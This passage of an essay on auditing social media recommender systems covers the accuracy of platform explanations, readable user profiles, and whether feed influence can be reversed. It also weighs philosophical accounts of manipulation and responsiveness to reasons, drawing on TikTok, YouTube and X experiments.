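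Audits like these go out of date. When Mosnar and colleagues repeated older TikTok audits in January and February 2025, they found that watching a video shaped the feed more than following its creator did. The earlier researchers had found the reverse. Mosnar and colleagues also found more random variation. Two accounts that behaved identically received videos whose hashtags overlapped by only 10 percent on average, compared with 35 percent in one of the earlier studies. This variation makes it hard to run the deletion test from outside. If an auditor creates two accounts that differ only in their comments, their feeds will differ a great deal anyway, so she will need many pairs to isolate the effect of the comments.

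Mosnar and colleagues then asked TikTok for the data it held on their accounts, and found that most of the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts used only through the website. An auditor working through the website might therefore blame TikTok for failing to mention a like that the system had never recorded. Missing records cannot account for the false explanations about comments, which referred to comments that nobody had made. Those explanations may have changed since Mousavi and colleagues collected their data.

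Advertisements are easier to test than ordinary posts because advertisers explicitly choose at least part of their audience, and European law requires platforms to explain the choice. Benzaamia and colleagues analysed 48,511 "Why am I seeing this ad?" notices that a browser extension had collected from consenting users in Germany. They called an explanation precise if it gave a specific value, such as "aged 18–24", and broad if it gave only a general category, such as "your activity". They found that 99.6 percent of Instagram's explanations were precise and 98.9 percent of YouTube's were broad.

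A precise explanation can be false, so Benzaamia and colleagues also ran a fidelity test on YouTube. They set up four new profiles: one not logged in, one with ad personalisation off, one with search history off, and one with both settings on. Each profile made the same searches, 60 in all, for things like renting a car, and 11 ads reached all four. YouTube listed the search terms as a reason for the ad only for the profile with both settings on. For the other three, it listed only the time of day and their general location. Benzaamia and colleagues infer that YouTube used the search terms every time but disclosed this to only one profile. They are probably right, although 11 ads is a small sample and the same campaign could have reached the profiles through different targeting. An auditor who bought the ads herself would know the targeting and could rule that out.

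They also compared what the platforms told users about ads with what the platforms published in their ad repositories, the searchable public records of ads. Of the targeting attributes shown to users, 46.5 percent on Google and 28.9 percent on X were missing from the public entry for the same ad. When the two accounts conflict, an auditor can tell that at least one is incomplete without knowing how the algorithm works. Auditors can rarely make this comparison for ordinary posts. Guo and Wei found that only 8 of the 114 recommendation cues led to any history, log or repository.

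### Can users predict what their own actions will do?

An accurate explanation may still be useless to the people who read it. A comprehension test measures whether users can predict the effects of their own actions after reading the explanation. Researchers could show it to half of a group of users, then ask everyone what their next fifty videos would contain if they watched a cooking video to the end, liked it, or pressed "not interested". The users would then do these things, and the researchers would compare the results with the predictions. If the people who had read the explanation predicted no better than the others, they had learned nothing they could use from it.

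An experiment on TikTok shows why the predictions might be poor. When Mosnar and colleagues had accounts watch videos on chosen topics for longer, the share of those videos in the feed rose steadily. When accounts liked videos on the same topics, the share fell at first, began to rise only after about 1,000 videos, and then overtook the share in the accounts that had only watched. Someone told "You liked similar videos" would hardly guess that liking a recipe might bring her fewer recipes for the next few days. Some of the likes may never have reached the recommender, which could partly explain the pattern, but a user of the website would have had the same problem.

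Researchers have more often asked people about their experience of explanations. In *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues*, Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 515 American adults about which cues they found in their own feeds and how they experienced them. Wu and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had tried a mock-up of TikTok with sliders for how much each kind of data should count and coloured icons showing which kind had contributed most to each recommendation. Participants reported that these features helped them see how their actions affected what they were shown. Because the mock-up had no real feed, the study could not test whether they could predict one correctly.

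Current platforms give users little basis for predicting what their actions will do. Guo and Wei found that 86 percent of the cues that let users do something, such as hide a post, did not state what the action would lead to. Platforms have some good reasons to say less. Counterfactual explanations, which tell a user what she would have to change to get a different result, are the most useful for prediction. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* that they are also the most useful to anyone trying to manipulate the rankings. They add that an explanation such as "your friend clicked on this" may reveal something the friend wanted to keep private. These are reasons to leave out details, but they don't justify telling a user that she made a comment she never made.

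### Profiles in ordinary language

Most explanations are added to a system that works in some other way. A typical recommender represents each user as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and nobody can tell by reading it which preferences the numbers represent. In *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) propose replacing these numbers with a description of the user in ordinary language. They call the description scrutable if it is short and clear enough for the user to review and edit.

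In their proposal, the system first turns a person's ratings, stated preferences or past behaviour into a summary of limited length, then recommends items using only that summary. Suppose a viewer's profile reads, "Likes slow detective series. Avoids violence. Watches cartoons at weekends." A language model estimates how well the description of each programme matches the profile. The cartoons are there because her nephew used to visit, so she deletes the last sentence. The model estimates the matches again, and the cartoons move down the list.

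The word "only" in the second step matters most. If the profile is the system's sole source of information about the viewer, anything the system has learned about her and uses in ranking must appear there. The deletion test also becomes easy, because anyone who can edit the profile can remove a sentence and see how the ranking changes. If the company also feeds her viewing history to the ranking model, the profile becomes another explanation that may not match the ranking. In Brown's example of Farah, a system restricted to a written profile could have used her neighbourhood only if the profile mentioned it or included details from which it could be inferred.

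That last possibility limits the guarantee. A language model can draw conclusions that nobody wrote down. For example, it might infer from a sentence about nursery songs that a listener has a small child, and she can't see that inference when she reads the sentence.

*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) describes one such system, which has a language model write profiles from people's reviews and uses them instead of embeddings. The profiles leave out whatever people seldom mention in reviews. The average rating in the data was 4 out of 5, so the vast majority of profiles contain only things the person likes. A viewer who can't stand violence might have to add that herself. The system is also slower than an ordinary recommender.

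Readable profiles do not seem to make recommendations worse. *SteerEval* (2026) reports that most existing work found systems that use them about as accurate as conventional ones, and sometimes more accurate. Profiles may help most with new users, about whom a system has little data. But accuracy here means predicting people's choices or ratings, and a system could do that well yet respond badly when users edit their profiles. *SteerEval* therefore proposes a separate framework for testing whether the profiles can steer recommendations. Instructing a feed in ordinary language raises further problems, which belong under user controls.

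### Does a disclosed influence lose its force?

People often assume that disclosing an influence weakens it, or at least makes it more acceptable. These are separate effects, and disclosure can make an influence more acceptable without weakening it. On the view that autonomy is a right to decide for oneself, an honest notice removes the wrong of deceiving someone, even if she then does exactly what she would have done without the notice.

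Disclosure can weaken a recommender's influence only if users notice it, understand which way they are being pushed, and have some way to resist. The audits above cannot show whether people manage this, because they use automated accounts, which have no tastes for a feed to change.

The screen-time experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song suggests that people can be aware of an influence and still fail to resist it. The participants who chose binding limits must already have known that they used their phones more than they wanted to. If knowing this had been enough to stop them, they would have had little use for the limits. But they may have known nothing about how particular apps held their attention, so a better explanation might still have helped.

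A disclosure might also strengthen an influence. "This video is popular in your country" is a reason for recommending the video, but it is also something an advertiser would say to get someone to watch. If a user is told "You commented on similar videos" when she never did, she may come to believe that she cares about the subject, much as Farah drew a false conclusion about herself from her feed.

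Suppose a video service finds that 40 percent of viewers go on to another episode without autoplay, and 60 percent do with it. The service then adds a notice saying, "The next episode starts automatically because people watch more when it does." Autoplay still raises the figure from 40 to 60 percent. This could mean that viewers understand the influence and accept it, perhaps because they like not having to reach for the remote. It could also mean that the notice doesn't protect them, because they understand it but still watch the episode and then wish they had gone to bed.

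The 60 percent fits either reading, but it could also mean that nobody read the notice. The service could rule that out with a comprehension test. It could then ask viewers early in the evening how many episodes they want to watch, and let them choose autoplay on or off, with neither selected in advance. If most choose autoplay and stop about when they planned to, acceptance is the better explanation. If they decline it, or watch more episodes than they said they wanted to, the notice has not protected them. The answer will probably differ between viewers, and an average could hide a minority who badly want to stop.

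A company that claims its users accept an influence should have to prove it. Continuing to watch after a notice is weak evidence of acceptance, because Christman's test depends on reflection, and few people reflect in the five seconds before an episode starts. A company that believes its users accept autoplay can easily test this by leaving it off until they choose to turn it on.

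## Can a recommender's influence be reversed?

Deleting a viewing history resets the system's state but not the user's, and the user usually still follows the same accounts. Researchers therefore have to test reversal separately for the system's records and for the person.

### Clearing what the system has learned

A user who wants different recommendations can delete her history, or she can watch different things until the recommendations change. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues measured how long the second method takes on YouTube in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024).

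Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots were logged-in accounts that replayed the viewing of real people. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research firm Nielsen had recorded. Each bot watched the same videos as its human model, in the same order, and spent longer on the ones the person had watched for longer. To test what they call "forgetting time", the researchers chose 44 people who had watched a lot of far-right channels. One bot watched 30 videos from such a person's history, then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate channels, while another bot continued with the far-right history. The two bots had identical records up to the switch, so any lasting difference in their recommendations came from the change in viewing.

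The recommendations in the sidebar beside each video looked like those of a moderate viewer within about 30 videos, and far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar between the 30th and the 40th. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but a small share of far-right videos kept appearing there until the comparison ended at 90. When other bots built up a longer history of 120 far-right videos before switching, the sidebar changed just as fast, but the homepage changed more slowly.

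Thirty videos is about a week's viewing for someone who watches four a day. But the bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, so the result may not hold if YouTube also discounts old views by date. The experiments ran in early 2023 and covered only desktop use.

More importantly, forgetting time measures only how quickly YouTube adjusts to a user who has already changed her mind. The bots changed their viewing completely and at once, which was easy because they have no tastes. The reader whose value for angry posts has risen to 8 will keep clicking on them, so the system will have nothing to forget. Forgetting time may also be a poor measure of how easily YouTube's own influence can be undone. In another experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots following the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos, on average, than the people whose histories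 they had copied, so those people's far-right viewing probably owed more to their own tastes than to the recommender.

Deleting the watch history seems to be faster than waiting. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused more than 150 accounts, clearing the history when they needed a clean account, and the first recommendations afterwards showed no sign of the earlier topics. This is encouraging, though they report it as a check on their method rather than as a finding. YouTube also lets logged-in users remove single videos from their history, as *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes, which is useful when someone else has watched videos on their account.

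Other platforms offer a single reset button. Instagram's covers the main feed, the Explore page and the short videos called Reels. According to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024), recommendations "start to personalize again over time" after a reset, and the user can also review the accounts she follows and unfollow some. Fortune (2024) reported that the reset doesn't delete her data from the app, so she has to trust Meta not to use the old records for her recommendations.

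No independent audit of these buttons seems to exist. Mosnar and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had not audited Instagram's recommender. The closest later work is a study of TikTok, *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues. They trained accounts to show interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting, then made exact copies of them by replaying their traffic to TikTok's servers. For 200 videos, the copies either skipped the topic or marked it "Not Interested", and they saw less of it. Some copies then watched the topic again for another 200 videos, and it came to dominate many of their feeds. This happened more often with cooking and fitness than with betting.

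Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, and they identify it by comparing the copies that resumed watching with copies that kept rejecting the topic. That comparison can't show whether the system kept a record of the old interest or learns quickly about anybody's interests. Either way, the danger is similar for someone trying to give up betting videos, because giving in on a few evenings could bring the videos back.

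The copying method would be a good way to test a reset button. Researchers could make two copies of an account with a long history, reset one, and open a new account. They would then play the same videos on all three. If the reset worked, the reset account's feed should look like the new account's. If the reset account's feed drifted back towards the untouched copy's faster than the new account's did, the company must have kept using something from before the reset.

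### Seven weeks on X's feed

Bots can't show whether people change back. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which one the person had used before, and paid participants a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey had 4,965 respondents.

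Before the experiment, 76 percent of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 percent used the chronological one. In each group, Gauthier and colleagues compared people who switched to the other feed with people who kept the one they had. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
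|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right-hand column is. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved people by 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party.

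Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed and fewer posts from news organisations (11 percent of the feed, compared with 27 percent). People who switched the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative political activists. Those activists' posts then appear in either feed, so switching the algorithm off later wouldn't remove them.

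Data from a smaller set of participants, who let a browser extension record what each feed would show them, support this explanation. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, higher in the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on than in those of people who had left it off. Going back to the chronological feed would not have restored the one these users had left, because choosing a feed on X changes how the system selects and orders posts but keeps the list of accounts that the earlier feed helped the user build.

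### Did anyone actually change back?

The experiment didn't directly test whether the algorithm's influence can be reversed, because no participant switched it on and then off again. The people who moved in a conservative direction and the people who failed to move back were different people. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that switching the algorithm on shifted opinions "but switching it off did not reverse them". A summary by Nature Asia goes further and claims that the effects endure after the algorithm is removed, but the experiment doesn't directly show either claim.

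The people who switched the algorithm off may have had no effects to reverse. Participants who were already on the chronological feed had rejected X's default, so they may care more about control or react more strongly to a change in what they see. If long-standing users of the algorithm were never very susceptible to it, switching it off would do nothing to them, even if its effects on other people faded quickly. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out differences in personality.

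Their explanation is still the more likely one, because the change in followed accounts would produce exactly this kind of persistence.

A longer experiment could settle whether a recommender's influence can be reversed. Researchers would switch users from a chronological feed to the algorithm for seven weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed for another seven, and then survey everyone again.

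Outside researchers have mostly praised the study. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán calls it rigorous but notes that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over a longer period. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi thinks the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which happened to be conservative content in that setting, so the direction of the political shift could differ elsewhere.

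No one seems to have published a replication of the effect on attitudes. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) also compares the algorithmic and chronological feeds of real Twitter users, but it studies content rather than opinions. It examines which political accounts gain visibility and whether the accounts' own behaviour explains the difference. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) builds on the X experiment with a simulation. In the simulation, a chronological feed spreads users' attention more evenly across the accounts they already follow, but this can't show whether real people's opinions recover.

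The null result from switching the algorithm off matches an earlier one. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. The X experiment suggests that the algorithms may have already influenced these users before the switch, though many readers took the Meta result as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence.

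### A measure of reversal

The longer experiment would supply the numbers for a simple measure of reversibility. The measure is only illustrative, and researchers have not adopted it as a standard:

reversibility = 1 − (gap from the control group after a break ÷ gap at the end of exposure)

Suppose a control group scores 50 on some attitude. People who have used a feed for ten weeks score 60, and after ten weeks away from it they score 58. The gap has shrunk from 10 to 8, so reversibility is 1 − 8/10, or 0.2. A full return to 50 would give 1, and no change would give 0. If their score rose above 60 during the break, reversibility would be negative.

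The control group has to answer the survey both times, because opinions also change for reasons unrelated to the recommender. If an election raised the control group's score to 53 during the break, the remaining gap between the groups would be 5 and reversibility would be 0.5. An analyst who looked only at the exposed group would see a fall from 60 to 58 and report 0.2.

The measure is unreliable when the original effect is small. The estimate of 0.12 from X has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. If a later survey found a remaining gap of exactly 0.06, reversibility could be anywhere from −0.5 to about 0.7. A platform with millions of users could measure reversibility much more precisely than outside researchers can.

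A researcher could also use the measure to find out where an effect persists. Suppose that before the break, a random half of the exposed group unfollowed every account they had discovered through the feed. If they returned to 53 and the others to 58, reversibility would be 0.7 with the unfollowing and 0.2 without it. Half of the original shift would have depended on the followed accounts.

### The objection from learning

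People often want an influence to last, as the woman who learned to read as an adult did, but the measure gives lasting influences its worst score. If a French course raises its students' scores from 50 to 60 and they still score 60 a year later, its reversibility is 0, even though the students wanted to keep what they learned. If they had forgotten it all and fallen back to 50, its reversibility would be 1.

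A defender of reversibility could exempt learning, but someone would have to decide what counts as learning. This is easy for French, where an examiner can mark the answers. It is much harder for the people on X who came to see the investigations into Trump as unacceptable. Some would say they had learned something the newspapers had left out, while their critics would say activists had misled them. An auditor who settled this would be judging the content of political opinions, which the procedural conditions were supposed to avoid.

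A better reply is that low reversibility calls for more care beforehand. A tattoo is no worse than a haircut, but a tattooist has more reason to check that the customer is sure. A platform that knows a new ranking system will have lasting effects should try it on fewer people, tell them more about it and make it easier to decline. On this view, a low reversibility score is a reason to apply the other conditions more strictly, and is not in itself a fault.

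### Leaving, resetting and revising

A weaker standard could allow the effects to persist but require that users can leave the platform, that they can undo what the system has inferred about them, or that they can revise the tastes they have acquired.

Leaving a platform can affect users' political views. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook. Deactivation in 2018 reduced political polarisation, and deactivation around the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, although that result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Changing the feed's order had no such effect, perhaps because deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. But a right to leave would require very little of platforms, since almost all of them already allow it. Users who leave to escape a ranking system also lose their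 friends' messages and photographs.

A right to undo the system's inferences burdens the user much less, and auditors can test it in days with bots. It would help the father whose music service recommends nursery songs, because his tastes never changed. It might help the reader of angry posts for only a week. She would still have a taste for anger, so she would click on the same sort of posts in her neutral feed, and the system would infer that taste again.

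The ability to revise a taste comes closest to what Dworkin meant by autonomy in his later work, and it avoids the objection from learning. The student of French can't forget the language at will, but she can decide that she no longer cares about it and do something else with her evenings. Researchers could test for this ability by measuring reversibility only among people who want to go back. They would explain to the exposed group how the feed had changed their scores, ask who wanted the old taste back, and give a random half of those people help, such as a cleared history and a list of accounts to unfollow. If the people with help returned to 52 and the rest stayed at 58, reversibility would be 0.8 with help and 0.2 without. People who were glad of the new taste could keep it, and their change would not count against the platform.

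No platform can guarantee that a user will succeed in changing her tastes, so the requirement should cover only the obstacles the platform controls. Users should at least have a right to undo the system's inferences about them, because a user who wants to change will struggle if the system keeps offering what she is trying to give up. The results from X suggest that this right should extend to followed accounts. A platform could record which accounts a user followed after the recommender suggested them, show her the list with dates, and let her unfollow them all at once.

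## Can anyone tell whether a feed lets users respond to reasons?

Responsiveness to reasons means being able to see a reason to do something and act on it. A right to unfollow accounts helps only users who do both. This is the hardest of the four conditions to check, because it requires studying how people decide rather than looking at a settings menu. Researchers could probably show that one feature, such as autoplay, makes people less responsive to their reasons. Judging a whole feed is much harder, and the philosophers who have proposed standards for this mostly admit they don't yet have a practical way to apply them.

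### Recognising a reason and acting on it

A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is a consideration that moves someone to act. Suppose a student has an exam at nine tomorrow. The exam is a normative reason to close the video app at midnight, even if she has forgotten about it. If she goes to bed because of the exam, it is also her motivating reason. If she stays up because a video has convinced her that tired people remember more, she has a motivating reason but no normative one, because the claim is false.

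Fischer and Ravizza wanted to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they look at the process that produces an action, such as deliberation or habit. For the person to be responsible, the process must be their own and must respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza test whether it responds to reasons by imagining the same process at work in other circumstances. They divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them.

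They set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. Receptivity requires that the reasons a person would recognise form a pattern that makes sense. A viewer who would see a flight at six in the morning as a reason to stop watching, but not a flight at five, fails this requirement. Reactivity requires only one imagined case in which the person acts on a good reason, so a man who would watch through his sister's wedding and stop only for a smoke alarm would count as reactive. That standard may be sensible for deciding whether to blame someone, but it is too low for judging a feed.

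Their focus on the process is more useful here. A woman may compare two films carefully at eight in the evening and let five episodes run at one in the morning. Her intelligence and values are the same at both times, but the process that determines what she watches is less responsive to reasons at one. A test therefore has to examine choices people make in the app. A questionnaire about how they generally make decisions, like the one Varshney proposes, could easily miss the difference.

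### Why Graff drops the manipulator's intention

The main example in Graff's *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) is Alice, who uses a fictional social network called Sharely. One evening she scrolls past photographs of her friends at parties and grows unhappy about staying at home. She then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. Sharely showed it at that moment because its algorithm had learned that people like Alice click on such advertisements in the evening after seeing such photographs. Many critics would say that the app manipulates her. Graff agrees that something may be wrong but thinks manipulation is a poor way to identify it.

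The standard philosophical accounts of manipulation come from Robert Noggle and Marcia Baron. Noggle describes manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals that the manipulator himself accepts. Baron treats it as a vice, a wrong attitude towards steering other people. Both accounts require someone with an intention or an attitude, which Graff argues is reasonable between people. If Alice's friend Brandon had invited her to the concert while she was feeling insecure, her decision might have been just as poor, but he would not have manipulated her, since he knew nothing about her mood.

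It is hard to say who has the intention in Sharely's case. It could be the company, but philosophers disagree about whether companies have intentions beyond those of their members, and a company controls its public statements too carefully for them to be good evidence. It could be an individual employee, but each employee may truthfully deny having intended or foreseen an effect that the company as a whole could have predicted. It could also be the algorithm, but whether algorithms have intentions is at least as controversial as whether companies do.

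Graff therefore proposes the autonomy risk view. On this view, an online influence is wrong if it predictably risks undermining people's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained, unless something else justifies it. He compares this to negligence by a landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos. The landlord wrongs them even if nobody can prove that the building caused a particular tenant's cancer. Similarly, a regulator wouldn't have to prove that Sharely caused Alice's decision.

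Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen object that approaches like this assume people would have acted autonomously without the influence, when ordinary surroundings often lead them astray too. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees, so his criticism requires only that a feed make people substantially less able to exercise it than they would otherwise be. This is a good reply, but it depends on the empirical claim that people can generally exercise autonomy better away from these feeds. He supports that claim mainly with an argument about how platforms train their algorithms.

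### Reasons of one's own

Graff sets two conditions for an autonomous life. First, a person must be able, often enough, to act for motivating reasons that are also normative, meaning that they count in favor of the action. The person doesn't have to think through these reasons beforehand, but should be able to connect them to the action on reflection. Second, their decisions must fit reasonably well with their commitments and plans. There are often good reasons for several ways of spending an evening, and a person's commitments help make some of those reasons their own.

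Alice, for instance, has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. If Sharely draws her away from French every time she logs in feeling insecure, she loses some of her authorship of how she spends her evenings. A concert may still be a good way to spend an evening, and going to one doesn't harm her autonomy. Graff allows people to have varied commitments and to change them, so Alice can meet this condition either by following her plan or by knowingly giving it up.

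A feed can undermine each condition by weakening the user's abilities or by creating circumstances in which even a capable person can't be expected to use them. This gives Graff four categories, each shown here with an invented example.

| | Response to normative reasons | Coherence with commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened abilities | After months of short clips, she struggles to follow a long argument | After months of comparing herself with popular friends, she lacks the confidence to stick to a plan |
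| Bad circumstances | A false health claim looks like a news report | An advertisement for a night out appears whenever she feels lonely |

The two rows need different evidence. A one-evening experiment could detect a misleading post or a badly timed advertisement, but a loss of ability might take months to appear. Graff cites research linking heavy social media use to poorer attention and memory, and notes that the findings on self-esteem are inconclusive.

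He thinks the risks are likely because platforms train their algorithms to show whatever increases viewing time or clicks, whether or not it gives the user a reason. The algorithms can also use detailed behaviour, such as scrolling and cursor movements, to detect what works on a particular person at a particular moment. Moderators can remove a false post for everyone, but they can't know when an otherwise harmless post will exploit Alice's insecurity.

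A better explanation would solve only part of the problem. Suppose Sharely told Alice that it chose the advertisement because her activity suggested she wanted livelier evenings. If she thought about this and agreed, she would be responding to a reason, but the reason might still conflict with her plan to learn French. Graff distinguishes between inducing a state of mind that makes certain reasons seem stronger and exploiting one that already exists. Sharely could do either. In 2017, *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document that described detecting when teenagers felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied using this to target advertisements, so the document is evidence only that it could detect these feelings.

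Graff gives no clear-cut criteria for recognising wrongful influence and doubts that a complete set exists. The features he describes are reasons to investigate a platform, but a platform that has them may not be influencing its users wrongfully. His examples are mostly illustrations, and he leaves a thorough review of the evidence to later work.

Graff also stays neutral about what makes something a normative reason. On a procedural view like Bernard Williams's, a person's reasons depend on what she would want after deliberating rationally. On a substantive view like Derek Parfit's, some things are worth wanting whatever she would conclude. Both camps can accept Graff's conditions, but an auditor would eventually have to choose between the two views. If a viewer would still want angry posts after careful deliberation, an auditor who followed Williams might find nothing wrong, while one who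 followed Parfit might object.

### What explains the recommendation?

Other philosophers argue that manipulation doesn't require intention. In "Manipulative Machines" (2022), which Graff discusses, Jessica Pepp and colleagues count an influence as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to affect people in that way. The influence must also tend to bypass people's rational decision-making, according to *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short account of the same view that uses Instagram's algorithm as its example. By this test, Brandon did not manipulate Alice, because he would have sent the same invitation if she had been in a good mood.

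Suppose engineers train a feed to maximise watch time. The feed recommends a clip that stops just before the ending, because similar clips have kept similar people watching. If those people kept watching against their better judgement, the clip meets both requirements. The feed recommends a cooking lesson for the same reason, but the people who watched similar lessons may have wanted to learn to cook. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor must know why people watched, which watch-time records don't show.

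Graff objects that usually nobody can explain a complex learning algorithm's outputs, and that this shouldn't excuse a company from blame. The objection is strongest for single recommendations. To investigate general patterns, a company could train a second version of the system without viewing data from videos that started automatically, then compare what the two versions recommend. If the second version recommended far fewer unfinished clips, autoplay's tendency to keep people watching would partly explain why the original feed had so many.

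Michael Klenk's test in *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) also depends on explanation. He defines manipulation as purposeful influence whose method is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person influenced. The purpose can be the system's function, so no individual has to intend the effect. Klenk applies this definition to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system selects whatever serves its goal, regardless of whether a video gives the viewer a reason to watch it.

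By this test, the watch-time feed manipulates its users with both the cooking lesson and the unfinished clip. Klenk accepts similar results elsewhere. He suspects that a politician is manipulating voters if she gives them sound arguments only because she expects arguments to win the election. He also denies that manipulation is always wrong, since parents often have to influence small children without revealing reasons. But the test is a problem for auditors because it gives every feed ranked purely by watch time the same verdict, however good or bad the feed's effects.

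Klenk suggests comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen in order to reveal reasons, but he says the idea needs more work before it is a usable test. His earlier paper, *(Online) Manipulation*, gives the example of the meditation app Headspace and its "Mindful Moments" notifications. One can ask whether the designers would have used the notifications even if these had revealed no reasons to be mindful. On Klenk's definition, a "yes" indicates manipulation. His manuscript has "no" here, apparently by mistake. Outsiders would struggle to answer the question because they would need the company's records of why it chose the notifications.

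Klenk explains in the same paper why transparency can't replace this condition. He imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans to have children. As she nears thirty, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she begins to doubt her decision. If manipulation had to be hidden, Zaire's expertise would make her immune by definition. Klenk adds that governments using that definition would be tempted to educate the public and leave the companies alone.

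Applying Klenk's view, or that of Pepp and colleagues, requires evidence about why the system makes its recommendations. For Graff's view, the relevant evidence is how the recommendations affect people, which outside researchers have a better chance of collecting.

### Do choices follow the facts or the autoplay?

If a viewer is responding to reasons, her choice should change when the relevant facts change. It should change much less when the platform alters something that gives her no reason to watch or stop, such as a countdown or the expression on a face in a thumbnail. A video service could test this by randomly varying both at once. Suppose it recruits people who say beforehand that an episode's length matters to them late at night. At 11 p.m., it randomly offers them a short or long next episode, with autoplay on or off. The screen always clearly shows the episode's length. The invented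 figures below show the percentage of people who watch the episode in each case.

| | Autoplay off | Autoplay on |
|---|---|---|
| Next episode lasts 25 minutes | 60 | 75 |
| Next episode lasts 75 minutes | 30 | 70 |

Autoplay raises viewing in both rows, but more importantly, it makes people care less about length. The longer episode reduces viewing by 30 points without autoplay and by only 5 with it. Autoplay has largely replaced the viewers' own reason in determining what they do. If the right-hand column had been 75 and 45, autoplay would have increased viewing by 15 points in both rows and left viewers just as responsive to length.

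The service could then ask people who watched the long episode how long it was and whether they had thought they should stop. Those who didn't know its length may have failed to recognise the reason to stop, while those who knew and thought they should stop failed to act on it. A clearer label might help the first group, but the second probably needs autoplay turned off.

The weak point of this test is that features are hard to sort into reasons and non-reasons. A thumbnail can show what a video is about, a recipe is more useful before dinner than after it, and autoplay saves effort for someone who is washing dishes. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking viewers in advance what should matter, and by comparing thumbnails that other viewers rate as equally informative. They can't remove it completely, because a feed may have shaped what viewers think should matter.

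An average also doesn't show how individual viewers differ. A difference of 30 points could mean that every viewer cares somewhat about length, or that a third of them care a great deal and the rest ignore it. Fischer and Ravizza's question is about one person in many possible situations, so the nearest equivalent is to repeat the test with the same viewer on many evenings.

A platform could collect all the necessary data with an ordinary randomised trial. Outsiders could run a smaller version with a browser extension that hides thumbnails or stops autoplay for volunteers. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues changed how the feed selected and ordered posts, but it did not separately vary the facts users had about each post. It therefore measured how much the feed influenced users, but not how well they responded to reasons.

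### Would users stand by their choices later?

Another test is to ask people to judge their choices later, with more information. On the morning after the concert, a researcher could show Alice the photographs she had seen and tell her when the advertisement appeared and why Sharely selected it. The researcher would also remind her how she had planned to spend her evenings, then ask whether she would make the same choice again. This could check Graff's prediction that Alice may feel alienated from her decision once her insecurity fades.

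People regret plenty of choices that no algorithm influenced, so a high rate of regret would not be enough to condemn a feed. Researchers would have to assign users randomly to different feeds and compare the results. Suppose people on either feed stand by 80 percent of their choices when asked immediately. If a week later they stand by 75 percent on one feed but only 50 percent on the other, the second feed has failed. The researchers could give the fuller information to a random half of each group to find out whether the delay or the information made the difference.

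Experimenters would need a record of what each person saw and chose, a statement of their plans written before the experiment, and their later judgements. The plans are particularly important for Graff's second condition, which concerns patterns over months. Alice might think each of twenty evenings out was a good choice and still be dismayed to learn that she had opened her French book only twice.

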